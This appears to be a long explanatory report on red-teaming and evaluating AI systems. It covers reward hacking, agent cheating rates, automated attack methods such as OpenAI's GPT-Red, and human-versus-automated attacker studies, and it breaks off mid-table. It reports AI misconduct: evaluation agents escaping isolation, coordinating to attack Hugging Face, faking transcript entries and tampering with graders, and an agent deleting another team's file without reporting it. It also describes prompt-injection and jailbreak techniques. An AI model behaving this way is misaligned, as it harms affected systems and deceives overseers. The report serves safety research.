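Chatbots can also harm people who come to them for support. In another Microsoft operation, described by Bullwinkel and colleagues, testers played distressed users in conversations of several turns. One user had lost a loved one, another wanted mental health advice and a third expressed an intention to self-harm. The testers looked for replies that might damage such a person's wellbeing and did not try to get around any safeguards. This case also lacks published failure rates, so it can't show how common harmful replies were.

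The operation led Microsoft's red team to take a more systematic approach. The team began writing guidelines with research colleagues and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. For each type of harm, the guidelines describe a scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and list the possible effects on the user by severity. Without such examples, two testers could reach opposite conclusions about the same reply. This is one reason to involve clinicians in judging the replies.

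A conversation can be harmful even if no single reply looks harmful. Telling someone once that their despair makes sense may be kind, but an overly agreeable model might say it after every message, which could make the despair worse. OpenAI's safety tests in April 2025 included questions about suicide and health, but the company still released an update that could reinforce users' negative emotions. It later acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

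Fixed tests can catch the clearest failures, such as a chatbot that ignores an explicit statement about suicide. They work much less well on conversations, because a script written in advance can't respond to what the chatbot says. A test limited to opening messages would have missed much of the unsafe medical guidance in *TAF-MED*, which became more common after the first reply. A simulated user can carry on the conversation, but the result depends on how closely the simulation resembles a person in distress. Human testers can play such a person more realistically, but the role can be distressing.

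### How graded tasks teach agents to cheat

Agents trained with rewards can also learn reward hacking, which means satisfying a grader without doing the job the grader was supposed to measure. In a well-known early case, an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. A coding agent can similarly write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

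Training can spread such a habit quickly. Imagine that an agent's honest attempts at a hard coding task succeed 10% of the time, while a shortcut passes the tests 90% of the time. At first the agent takes the shortcut in only 5% of its attempts. Of every 1,000 attempts, about 95 pass honestly and 45 pass by cheating, so cheating accounts for 32% of the successes. If training makes the agent imitate its successful attempts, it will cheat in about 32% of its attempts in the next round, 81% in the round after that, and 97% in the one after that. Real training changes a model more gradually, but it pushes in the same direction whenever the grader can't tell the shortcut from the real solution.

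OpenAI found signs of this process in its own training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent whose task was to recreate a software package. The agent found a way to copy the original, submitted the copy and received a high reward. It had questioned in its written reasoning whether this was allowed. Attempts to search for hidden files, find the grading code and probe the limits of the tools became more common during one training run, and training reinforced them.

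The shortcuts also make test results less trustworthy. NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a test by finding information the test's designers didn't intend it to have. The agent's score then overstates its ability.

### Measuring how often agents cheat

Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026, as part of its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Its benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file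 that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

The table combines Gray Swan's figures with figures from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
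| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google made both the worst model in the table and one that cheated about an eighth as often, so models from the same developer can differ widely. The averages can also hide a problem concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra. A company whose work resembled that scenario would have a much less reliable agent than the score suggests.

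The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, where agents have to find a hidden code without breaking the rules. AISI reported in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) that every model tested tried to cheat in some runs. A Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475 runs) for GPT-5.4. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less, which suggests that training methods matter more than general ability. AISI treats its figures as minimums because the language model it used to search the records may have missed some cases.

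When asked whether they had cheated, the agents didn't consistently admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

These results show that a fixed test can catch many forms of cheating if its designers check what the agent did and not only whether it succeeded. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes this easier by building shortcuts into ordinary computing tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. No person or language model has to recognise the cheating. But the program detects only these built-in shortcuts, and an agent may find one that nobody anticipated.

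### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a cybersecurity test at OpenAI turned into a real attack. The company was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a known software weakness to retrieve a hidden code. The agents were supposed to work separately and, in many cases, without internet access. Some got around both restrictions. Over several days, they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, though nobody had told them to attack it. They reached many of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

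OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the agents with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to find out what they could do.

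The immediate cause was a set of tasks that the agents couldn't complete. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR explains that many ExploitGym tasks are impossible because the specified weakness doesn't allow the required attack. An agent that gives up on such a task gets no credit, so, like the model on the 100-question test, it can't lower its score by trying something else. Some of the agents had enough computing budget to keep trying for days.

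Many of the agents had already obtained the hidden code by cheating, but after reading the benchmark's published description, they expected the grader to check how they had got it. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked, more than to steal answers. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how the code was obtained, so the agents could have submitted it straight away and received full marks, and the benchmark would have recorded their cheating as skill at hacking.

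Nobody could therefore have learned anything about the attack from the score. A fixed test of impossible tasks could have shown in advance that these models tended to break rules when they were stuck. AISI saw a smaller example when a configuration error made one of its own tests unsolvable. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems, and set off a security alert. Testers can create this situation deliberately by giving an agent a task with no honest solution and checking whether it reports the problem. That would reveal the tendency, but testers probably couldn't use the result to predict how hundreds of cooperating agents with the same tendency would behave.

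Cooperation seems to have changed the agents' behaviour. Some noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and then joined in. OpenAI found that agents didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents. One agent paused after recognising that a step was unauthorised, and another then gave it the go-ahead and a six-minute deadline.

Later experiments support the idea that bad behaviour can spread in this way. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The habit also carried over to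 new problems, on which 70% of agents cheated if they had previously seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

Vaid assigned what the agents saw, so these differences are good evidence that seeing a cheat causes more cheating. An agent that rarely cheats when working alone may therefore cheat more often in a group. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A red team testing a product that uses many agents would need to test them together. Removing a cheat that one agent has found may be too late if others have already seen it.

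The incident also showed that a test environment can itself need testing. An OpenAI team had noticed forbidden internet access and message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't realise how significant the activity was and allowed the cybersecurity tests to resume. Hugging Face shut the agents out of its systems on 13 July, but agents at OpenAI continued to attack OpenAI's own research network and gained full control of part of it. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests.

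The agents' reasoning about how the grader worked points to a wider problem. Models that suspect they are being tested are harder to assess, because they may behave differently in ordinary use.

Records of what agents did can be unreliable too. METR estimated that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained entries that the agents had deliberately faked. All the fakes it found were small and easy to spot, and it saw no sign that agents had managed to erase evidence afterwards, though it couldn't rule that out. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. For example, it didn't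 make clear that one agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one.

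## How automated red-teaming works

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind and New York University used one language model to find faults in another (Perez, Huang et al., *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*). They tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. A second copy of Gopher wrote 500,000 questions from a one-line prompt, and the chatbot answered them. A smaller model, which the researchers had trained to recognise offensive language, flagged 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive.

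The researchers then tried to make the questions more effective. They tried putting questions that had worked into the prompt as examples, and training the question-writing model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning worked best, with a reward that rose with the classifier's confidence that the chatbot's answer was offensive. The chatbot then gave offensive answers to more than 40% of the questions, but the question-writing model kept repeating one line of questioning that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible".

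### The search loop

Current systems use the same basic loop. A program proposes inputs, an evaluator scores the target's replies, and the program uses the most promising inputs to update how it writes the next ones. If *x* is an input, *y* is the target's reply and *s*(*x*, *y*) is the evaluator's score, the program looks for an *x* that maximizes the average of *s*(*x*, *y*), since the target may reply differently to the same input each time.

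A graded score makes the search easier. If the evaluator records only success or failure and the first 1,000 inputs all fail, the results don't show which of them came closest. With a score between 0 and 1, the program can build on an input that scored 0.2.

Gradient search starts with a chosen reply, such as an agreeable opening, and calculates how changing each token of the input would affect the probability of that reply. The calculation runs backwards through the target model's weights, so the tester needs a copy of them and enough computing power to run the whole model many times. Tokens can't change gradually, so the program uses the result to shortlist replacements, tries them and keeps the best. Researchers use this method to produce strings of apparent gibberish that get models to comply.

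Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, point out that real users are unlikely to write such strings. They also describe work in which strings optimised on open models succeeded against some commercial ones, but OpenAI notes that such attacks often transfer poorly. An outsider without a commercial model's weights has to rely on this transfer, but the company that made the model does not.

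In refinement by a second model, an attacker model reads the target's reply and rewrites its attack. This needs much less access, since the tester only has to send messages and read the answers. Neither model needs any training, and an attack may take only ten or twenty tries. *PIPES* (2026), a study of defences for agents, used a demanding version of this test, in which the attacker model saw much more than a real attacker would. After each failure, it received the agent's reasoning, reply and proposed tool calls, the evaluator's feedback and the decisions of any active defence. It could make up to ten attempts per case.

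OpenAI measured how much it helps an attacker model to read the target's replies. It gave the same attacker the same number of queries, either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could learn from each result. The attacker broke more of the test cases when it worked in sequence, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of attacks. The program makes altered copies, tests them and keeps those that score best. Some versions keep the best attack in each category, such as a combination of topic and style, so a strong attack on one topic can't displace a weaker attack on another. The program only needs to send messages and read replies, but it may use many queries because most random changes don't help. Beutel and colleagues note that one such method produces varied attacks but requires people to do more to define variety.

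Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model's weights to make successful kinds of attack more likely. The tester must be able to train the attacker and query the target throughout training, so this method takes more resources than the other three. Most of those resources are needed at the start, though, and the trained attacker can then work on new targets. OpenAI used this method to test the browser agent in its ChatGPT Atlas product. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that a harmful task may take an agent tens or even hundreds of steps, and that only the end result shows whether the attack worked. Reinforcement learning can handle such delayed rewards.

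Companies now run these searches on a very large scale. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip, to look for universal jailbreaks.

### Why an attacker repeats itself

An attacker trained only for success is not rewarded for varying its attacks. Suppose it has learned two attacks, one that works 90% of the time and another that works 80%. Its average success rate is 85% if it uses them equally often, but 90% if it uses only the first. Training therefore pushes it towards a single attack, even though the developer needs to know about both weaknesses.

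Perez and colleagues tried to limit this by penalising the question-writer for moving too far from its original behaviour. In simplified form, they maximised

(1 − α) × reward − α × KL divergence from the original model,

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The run that kept returning to "invisible" had an α of 0.3. With α at 0.4, the questions became more varied but drew fewer offensive answers. This penalty preserves some of the variety that the model started with, but it doesn't reward the model for finding anything new.

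Automated red-teaming methods tend either to repeat known strategies or to produce novel attacks that don't work, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024).

### Rewarding variety

Beutel and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, rewarded variety directly. They first had a language model produce thousands of different goals for the attacker, each with its own yes-or-no question for judging success. They then trained an attacker to make several attempts in a row at the same goal, with the reward

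*R* = *R*(success) × *R*(example) × *R*(diversity) × *R*(length).

*R*(success) is the evaluator's score. *R*(example) is higher if the attack resembles a sample attack for that goal, which helps to keep different goals from leading to the same attack. It applies only to the first attempt. *R*(length) is lower for long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise seem varied just by adding irrelevant text. From the second attempt on, the diversity term is

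*R*(diversity) = 1 − (highest similarity to any earlier attempt).

To measure similarity, the researchers converted each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then removed the part of each list that reflected the attack's goal and compared what remained, which was mainly style and tactics.

If an attacker has already found one good attack, a near-copy with a success score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 gets a reward of 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, leaving aside the length term. A new approach with a success score of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.4 gets a larger reward, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, even though it is less reliable. Because the terms are multiplied, high scores on some can't make up for a score near zero on another.

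The table shows results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo. A variety of zero would mean that all the attacks had the same style.

| How the attacker learned | Attacks judged successful | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only, no training | 1% | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.05 |
| An earlier "curiosity" reward for novelty | 69% | 0.21 |
| Rewards specific to each goal | 89% | 0.31 |
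| The same, plus general diversity reward | 86% | 0.38 |
| The same, plus diversity reward for style | 79% | 0.48 |

The diversity reward made the attacks much more varied and somewhat less successful. The researchers trained each attacker three times and got quite different results from one run to the next, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

A bigger problem with the success rates is that an attack counted as successful if a general content classifier flagged the reply. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the attacks had achieved their assigned goals, the rate was only 15% for the attacker with goal-specific rewards and 3% for those that also had a diversity reward. The attackers had mostly produced whatever set off the classifier, regardless of their goals. The diversity measure was also imperfect, since the curiosity method's attacks looked fairly uniform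 to a human reader. A high diversity score is therefore weak evidence that a developer has found many different weaknesses.

### Training attackers and defenders together

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, applies reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much computing power as it had for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red trained against a group of defender models that were learning at the same time, an arrangement called self-play.

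Each round starts with an ordinary task for a defender, such as searching the web or fixing some code. The scenario specifies one place where GPT-Red can write, such as a search result, the body of an email or a few unimportant files. The scenario also sets a harmful goal, such as sending a private key to an outside address. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at that place. It can test drafts on the defender and revise them based on its response before submitting a final attack. The training system inserts this attack and lets the defender continue from that point.

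GPT-Red earns a reward only if its attack follows the rules and the defender carries out the harmful goal. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing the user's task, so it can't do well just by refusing to act. GPT-Red would break the rules, for example, if it changed the format of a search tool's output when a real attacker could control only the text of one web page. Programs and language models check for violations.

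In jailbreak scenarios, graders score how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. GPT-Red tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it. The graders reject attacks that already contain the harmful material and only request its translation, because the reply would give the attacker no new information.

When the attacker and defender are trained together, each must keep adapting to the other. In a smaller OpenAI experiment, the attacker's success rate fell each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then switched to another. Early attacks were often crude commands to ignore previous instructions, and the fake reasoning that Ye and colleagues studied appeared only later in training.

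The choice of opponents also affected how varied the attacks were. In preliminary runs with one defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of strategies. OpenAI then trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and tried each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender's weaknesses. Unlike Beutel and colleagues, OpenAI describes no reward for variety in GPT-Red's training.

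GPT-Red's attacks also worked on systems it had not trained against, including an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent by posing as a trusted administrator. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the agent to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancelled another customer's order.

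OpenAI gave GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 the same tools and ten data-theft tasks to see what the training had added. The two did about equally well on the easier tasks, but GPT-Red solved harder ones that GPT-5.5 did not. GPT-Red also successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in more of the 2025 competition's scenarios than human testers had.

### The effect on GPT-5.6

OpenAI mixed GPT-Red's attacks with ordinary tasks in GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning. For some sets of attacks, it measured how often each one worked, then used the weaker half for training and saved the stronger half for testing. It had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in the same way since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (its two accounts differ). OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal so that outsiders can't use it.

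The table lists OpenAI's tests separately because they used different attacks. In the direct tests, a message to the model conflicts with higher-ranking instructions. In the indirect tests, the attack is in outside material.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct: fake reasoning | GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% |
| Direct: OpenAI's hardest benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures as the best model of four months earlier |
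| Direct: GPT-Red's own attacks | 0.05% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Indirect: GPT-Red in the 2025 competition's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 |
| Indirect: people's attacks from that competition, replayed | None succeeded against GPT-5.6 |
| Indirect: attacks, datasets and a whole field of tasks left out of training | GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |

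The 0.05% figure covers attacks from the same attacker that helped train the model. The test sets in the last row are a better measure of how the model handles unfamiliar attacks, and GPT-5.6 failed on them between 11% and almost 50% of the time. These sets include the strongest attacks, and OpenAI notes that labelling errors and ambiguous cases sometimes make a perfect score impossible, so the true failure rates may be somewhat lower. The weaker results fit Ye and colleagues' argument that models mostly recognise attacks by their resemblance to earlier ones.

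Comparing GPT-5.6 with older models can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, since the models also differ in other ways. The smaller experiment is better evidence. It compared defenders trained against self-play attackers with defenders trained against attackers that never learned. The first group improved faster and eventually resisted more attacks in a separate set of tests. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6's general abilities and its willingness to carry out legitimate requests, and reports no loss in ordinary abilities, so the model did not become harder to attack simply by doing less.

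Automated red-teaming continues to find new weaknesses. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed a type of planted instruction that spreads like a computer worm. In simulations, agents that read the instruction copied it into their emails and files. OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulations and plans to train future models against such attacks.

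### Automating a whole test campaign

Testers with a good search method still have to connect it to the target, choose the attacks and decide how to score the replies. Toolkits such as Microsoft's PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit) supply components for this work. PyRIT includes strategies for multi-turn conversations, converters that turn a prompt into another form such as an image or audio, and a choice of scorers. Testers write code to combine these components, and if one attack fails, they have to set up another.

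In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent that does this assembly. It is a product of their company, Dreadnode. A tester types a goal in plain language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of altering a prompt and 130 scorers. It then writes a script, runs it and sorts the results by severity. The tester can ask for a different method without explaining the goal again.

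In a case study from May 2026, the agent tested Meta's Llama Scout on 68 harmful goals, using three attack methods with four kinds of alteration or none. It ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours, and the tester wrote no code.

Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of 85%, but only 401 of their 674 attacks (59.5%) produced a full jailbreak. Another 20 produced partial compliance, and 253 ended in refusal. The 85% matches the 573 "findings" of any severity, and since only 421 attacks got even partial compliance, at least 152 of those findings must have been refusals. The paper also gives success rates of 96% to 100% for each of the three attack methods. These can't average 85%, so those rates must measure something different. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies.

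The paper claims that the agent cuts the work from weeks to hours, though the researchers expect a full assessment to take days. The claim rests on their own experience, since they did not time people on the same task or compare the agent's choices with those of experts. The case study shows that one person can now start thousands of trials with a few sentences, which leaves much more output for someone to check.

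An agent can also investigate why an attack works. In Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, a team of agents has to write down a hypothesis, and what would disprove it, before designing an attack. One hypothesis was that a series of edits to a program's settings could remove a security check even though each edit looked harmless. The system keeps an explanation only after at least three confirmations and at least one successful attack, and only if

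(confirmations + 1) / (conclusive tests + 2) ≥ 0.6.

Three confirmations in four tests give 0.67, which is enough. Three in five give 0.57, which is not.

Mao and colleagues then allowed one attack on each new task, with no chance to revise it. Attacks based on the explanations succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best of five rival methods. On one of the three groups of tasks, however, replaying attacks that the benchmark's makers had published succeeded slightly more often.

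The researchers also removed the agent that audits the explanations. Success during the search fell only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but success on new tasks fell by almost 18 percentage points. A high success rate during a search is therefore a poor guide to whether the tester has found a general weakness. Fixing the conditions identified in the explanations also cut attack success by 41 points on one group of tasks.

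### Attackers that fool the scorer

The loop searches for attacks that score highly, but the score is only a proxy for harm. An attacker can earn a high score with a harmful reply or with a harmless one that the evaluator misjudges. The second case is another example of reward hacking, which Beutel and colleagues call an open problem for the field.

Toxicity classifiers can make absurd mistakes. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) lists a mild reply about whether cats can be friends with people, which a classifier rated as almost 99% likely to be toxic. An attacker model trained on this classifier's scores would learn to ask more questions that draw harmless replies like this one.

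Simple programs can also misjudge replies. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, the defender was instructed not to use emoji, symbols or pictograms, and a program checked its replies. An attacker learned to ask for answers in Chinese, and the program counted those answers as violations. OpenAI found that its attackers commonly exploited such ambiguities.

If the classifier that Perez and colleagues used had wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, about 5,000 of the 18,444 replies it flagged would have been mistakes. People can review a single batch of flagged replies and discard the errors. The problem grows when the classifier is used to train an attacker model, because an attacker rewarded for triggering one kind of mistake will trigger it more often.

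Missed failures are harder to notice. If an evaluator doesn't recognise a type of harm, the attacker gets no reward for causing it, so training steers the search away from it. People who review only the flagged replies will miss that harm too. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the score at which a reply counts as harmful, which catches more failures but gives reviewers more false alarms.

### Failures outside the search

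A search is also limited to the scenarios it receives. GPT-Red can invent a new way to steal a file through a search result because its scenarios include files, search results and theft. Nothing directs it to test how a chatbot treats a grieving user unless someone writes that scenario and a way to score it. OpenAI acknowledges that people may find scenarios or types of attack that GPT-Red misses, and says it has had less training on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks.

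Coverage can be uneven even within the chosen scenarios. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) found that trained attackers tended to abandon topics where they were failing and move to easier ones. A report may therefore list few failures on a topic because the target is robust there or because the attacker hardly tried. Perez and colleagues add that the attacker model's biases affect which subjects and groups of people it writes about. They advise developers to look at small clusters of failures as well as large ones, since a failure that is rare in the tests may be common in use.

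OpenAI announced GPT-Red on 15 July 2026, two days after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents. No outsider had planted an instruction telling those agents to break in, so a search for prompt injections would not have covered what they did. To find that failure with the same kind of loop, someone would first have had to write a scenario in which many agents could communicate while working on tasks they couldn't complete.

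## Human testers and automated attackers compared

People and programs can search the same system for a failure once someone has chosen what to look for and how to recognise it. In Li and colleagues' 2024 study, experienced testers broke defences far more often than automated attacks did. Three later comparisons seem to disagree. Users with automation did better in a study from April 2025, people did better in one from October 2025, and a program did much better in one from July 2026. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies counted success differently.

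### Practice challenges on Crucible

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 400 days of activity on Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. Each of its 30 language-model challenges had a set goal, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a secret string, and the site checked automatically whether a user had achieved it. Users could type into a chat window or write a program to send messages for them. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts.

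Just under 2% of those attempts succeeded, but the study's main measure was whether a user ever solved a given challenge. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used automation at least part of the time, compared with 47.6% of those they worked on only by hand. They used automation in 347 of roughly 6,600 user-challenge pairings, succeeding in 76.9% of the 160 that were fully automated and 63.1% of the 187 that also involved manual work. Some users probably wrote a program only after failing by hand, so the lower figure doesn't show that human involvement did harm.

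Users chose their own method, so those who automated their attacks may have been more skilled or more determined than the rest. These users also favoured certain challenges, but this doesn't explain the gap. Weighting each challenge's manual success rate by the number of users who automated it gives an average of about 48%, almost the same as the overall manual rate.

Persistence is a more likely explanation. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual ones. The researchers had to infer which sessions were automated, partly from the number of messages. They first labelled sessions of more than 1,000 messages as automated and those of ten or fewer as manual, so someone who gave up after three messages would count as a manual failure. They then used a classifier and two language models to sort less obvious cases. The two models' results differed considerably. Claude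 3.7 identified 580 automated sessions and GPT-4o identified 881.

Successful attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes by hand and 11.6 minutes with automation. One user got the secret in 12 messages by turning the request into a guessing game, while a program attacking a different challenge succeeded on its 614th message. Mulla and colleagues conclude that human intuition gives people a speed advantage on some creative tasks. But as they acknowledge, few people would write a program for a challenge they can solve in two minutes, so most of the quick solutions were bound to be manual. Their explanation also doesn't fit well with the results by type of challenge, because people were faster by a median of 13 minutes on challenges that called for systematic exploration, where a program might be expected to do best.

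Most of the targets were models already weak by 2025, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral. Dreadnode, the company behind Crucible, also makes the automated testing agent that Dheekonda and colleagues describe, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The study is good evidence that persistent attackers succeed more often, but it can't show how much a particular person would gain by automating.

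### Twelve defences

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested them with fixed sets of attacks or weak automated ones. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% against most of the defences.

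The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants tried to plant instructions in material that an agent would read while doing simulated office or travel tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. The researchers favoured shorter attacks in the scoring to encourage participants to keep refining them.

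The automated attacker was an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrote earlier attacks, guided by scores and written feedback. It could make up to 800 queries per scenario. People and the search both attacked 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and a defence. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 20 (69%).

That comparison is between up to about 500 people per scenario and a single run of the automated search, which could not restart after getting stuck. The search's progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so a longer run would probably not have helped much. Nasr and colleagues expect that several separate runs would help, because results varied a good deal between runs.

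Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two scenarios more than the search, and the search beat the other two participants. The search was therefore already competitive with a committed individual. Even this comparison is rough, since people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

### How pooling changes the result

A crowd can do very well even if most of its members do badly. Suppose that 300 people attack one scenario. Ten are experts, each with a 40% chance of success, and the other 290 have no chance. The average success rate is 10 × 0.4 / 300, or 1.3%. If the experts work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

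1 − (1 − 0.4)¹⁰ = 99.4%.

Now suppose that a program attacks the same scenario and has a 60% chance of success.

| Attacker | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| A randomly chosen participant | 1.3% |
| One expert | 40% |
| The program, in one run | 60% |
| At least one of the 300 participants | 99.4% |

Researchers could truthfully report that the program was 45 times as successful as the average person, or that people as a group were far more successful than the program. The group's high success rate doesn't depend on experts. If each of the 300 people had a 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99.8% of the time.

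The competition had scenarios much like this. Only 0.2% to 0.3% of participants' submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini when it was protected by a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A single successful submission was enough to count this setup as beaten by people.

Pooling results from several runs can help a program too. If the search had an independent 69% chance of success per run in every scenario, three runs would raise its success rate to 97%. If instead it always succeeded in 20 scenarios and could never succeed in the other nine, extra runs would change nothing. The published comparison is consistent with either case, so it doesn't show that people could do something the search could not.

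### GPT-Red and the 2025 competition

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red had succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios came from OpenAI's copy of Gray Swan's late-2025 competition on planted instructions, and GPT-Red had not trained on them.

The announcement doesn't give the number of people, attempts or scenarios behind the figures. The 13% is probably an average over people's attacks, since OpenAI's technical paper on GPT-Red compares average success rates. It is unlikely to be the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded. For their benchmark, Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine successful attacks on each model in each scenario, and 109 of the attacks they kept were on GPT-5.1. Twelve scenarios could supply at most 108, so people must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13, or 32% of the competition's 41 scenarios.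 The true share is probably higher because GPT-5.1 joined only for the final stage.

An average also covers people of very different ability. The 50 most active of the competition's 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the attempts and successes. OpenAI's comparison therefore doesn't show how GPT-Red would compare with the best human attackers, or with all the human attackers combined.

The same test included GPT-5.5, a general model without GPT-Red's special training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did about as well as people on average when it wrote a single attack without testing it first. It succeeded considerably more often when it could test drafts on the target and revise them, and GPT-Red did better still. This comparison is more informative than the 84% and 13% figures because all the automated attackers faced the same target and scenarios. Both the chance to revise and the extra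 training evidently helped.

GPT-Red may also have had better information than people. Its testing tool often reported the probabilities that the target gave to each token, which can show that an unsuccessful draft came close to working. Competition participants had to judge how close they were from the agent's responses.

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on a live product, the office vending machine, without a human competitor. GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, but OpenAI's researchers had chosen those goals, described the system to it and given it a close simulation to practise on. The test shows that GPT-Red can succeed outside benchmark scenarios, but not that it would have thought of attacking the prices or that a person with the same simulation would have failed.

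### Why the results do not form a trend

| | Mulla and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
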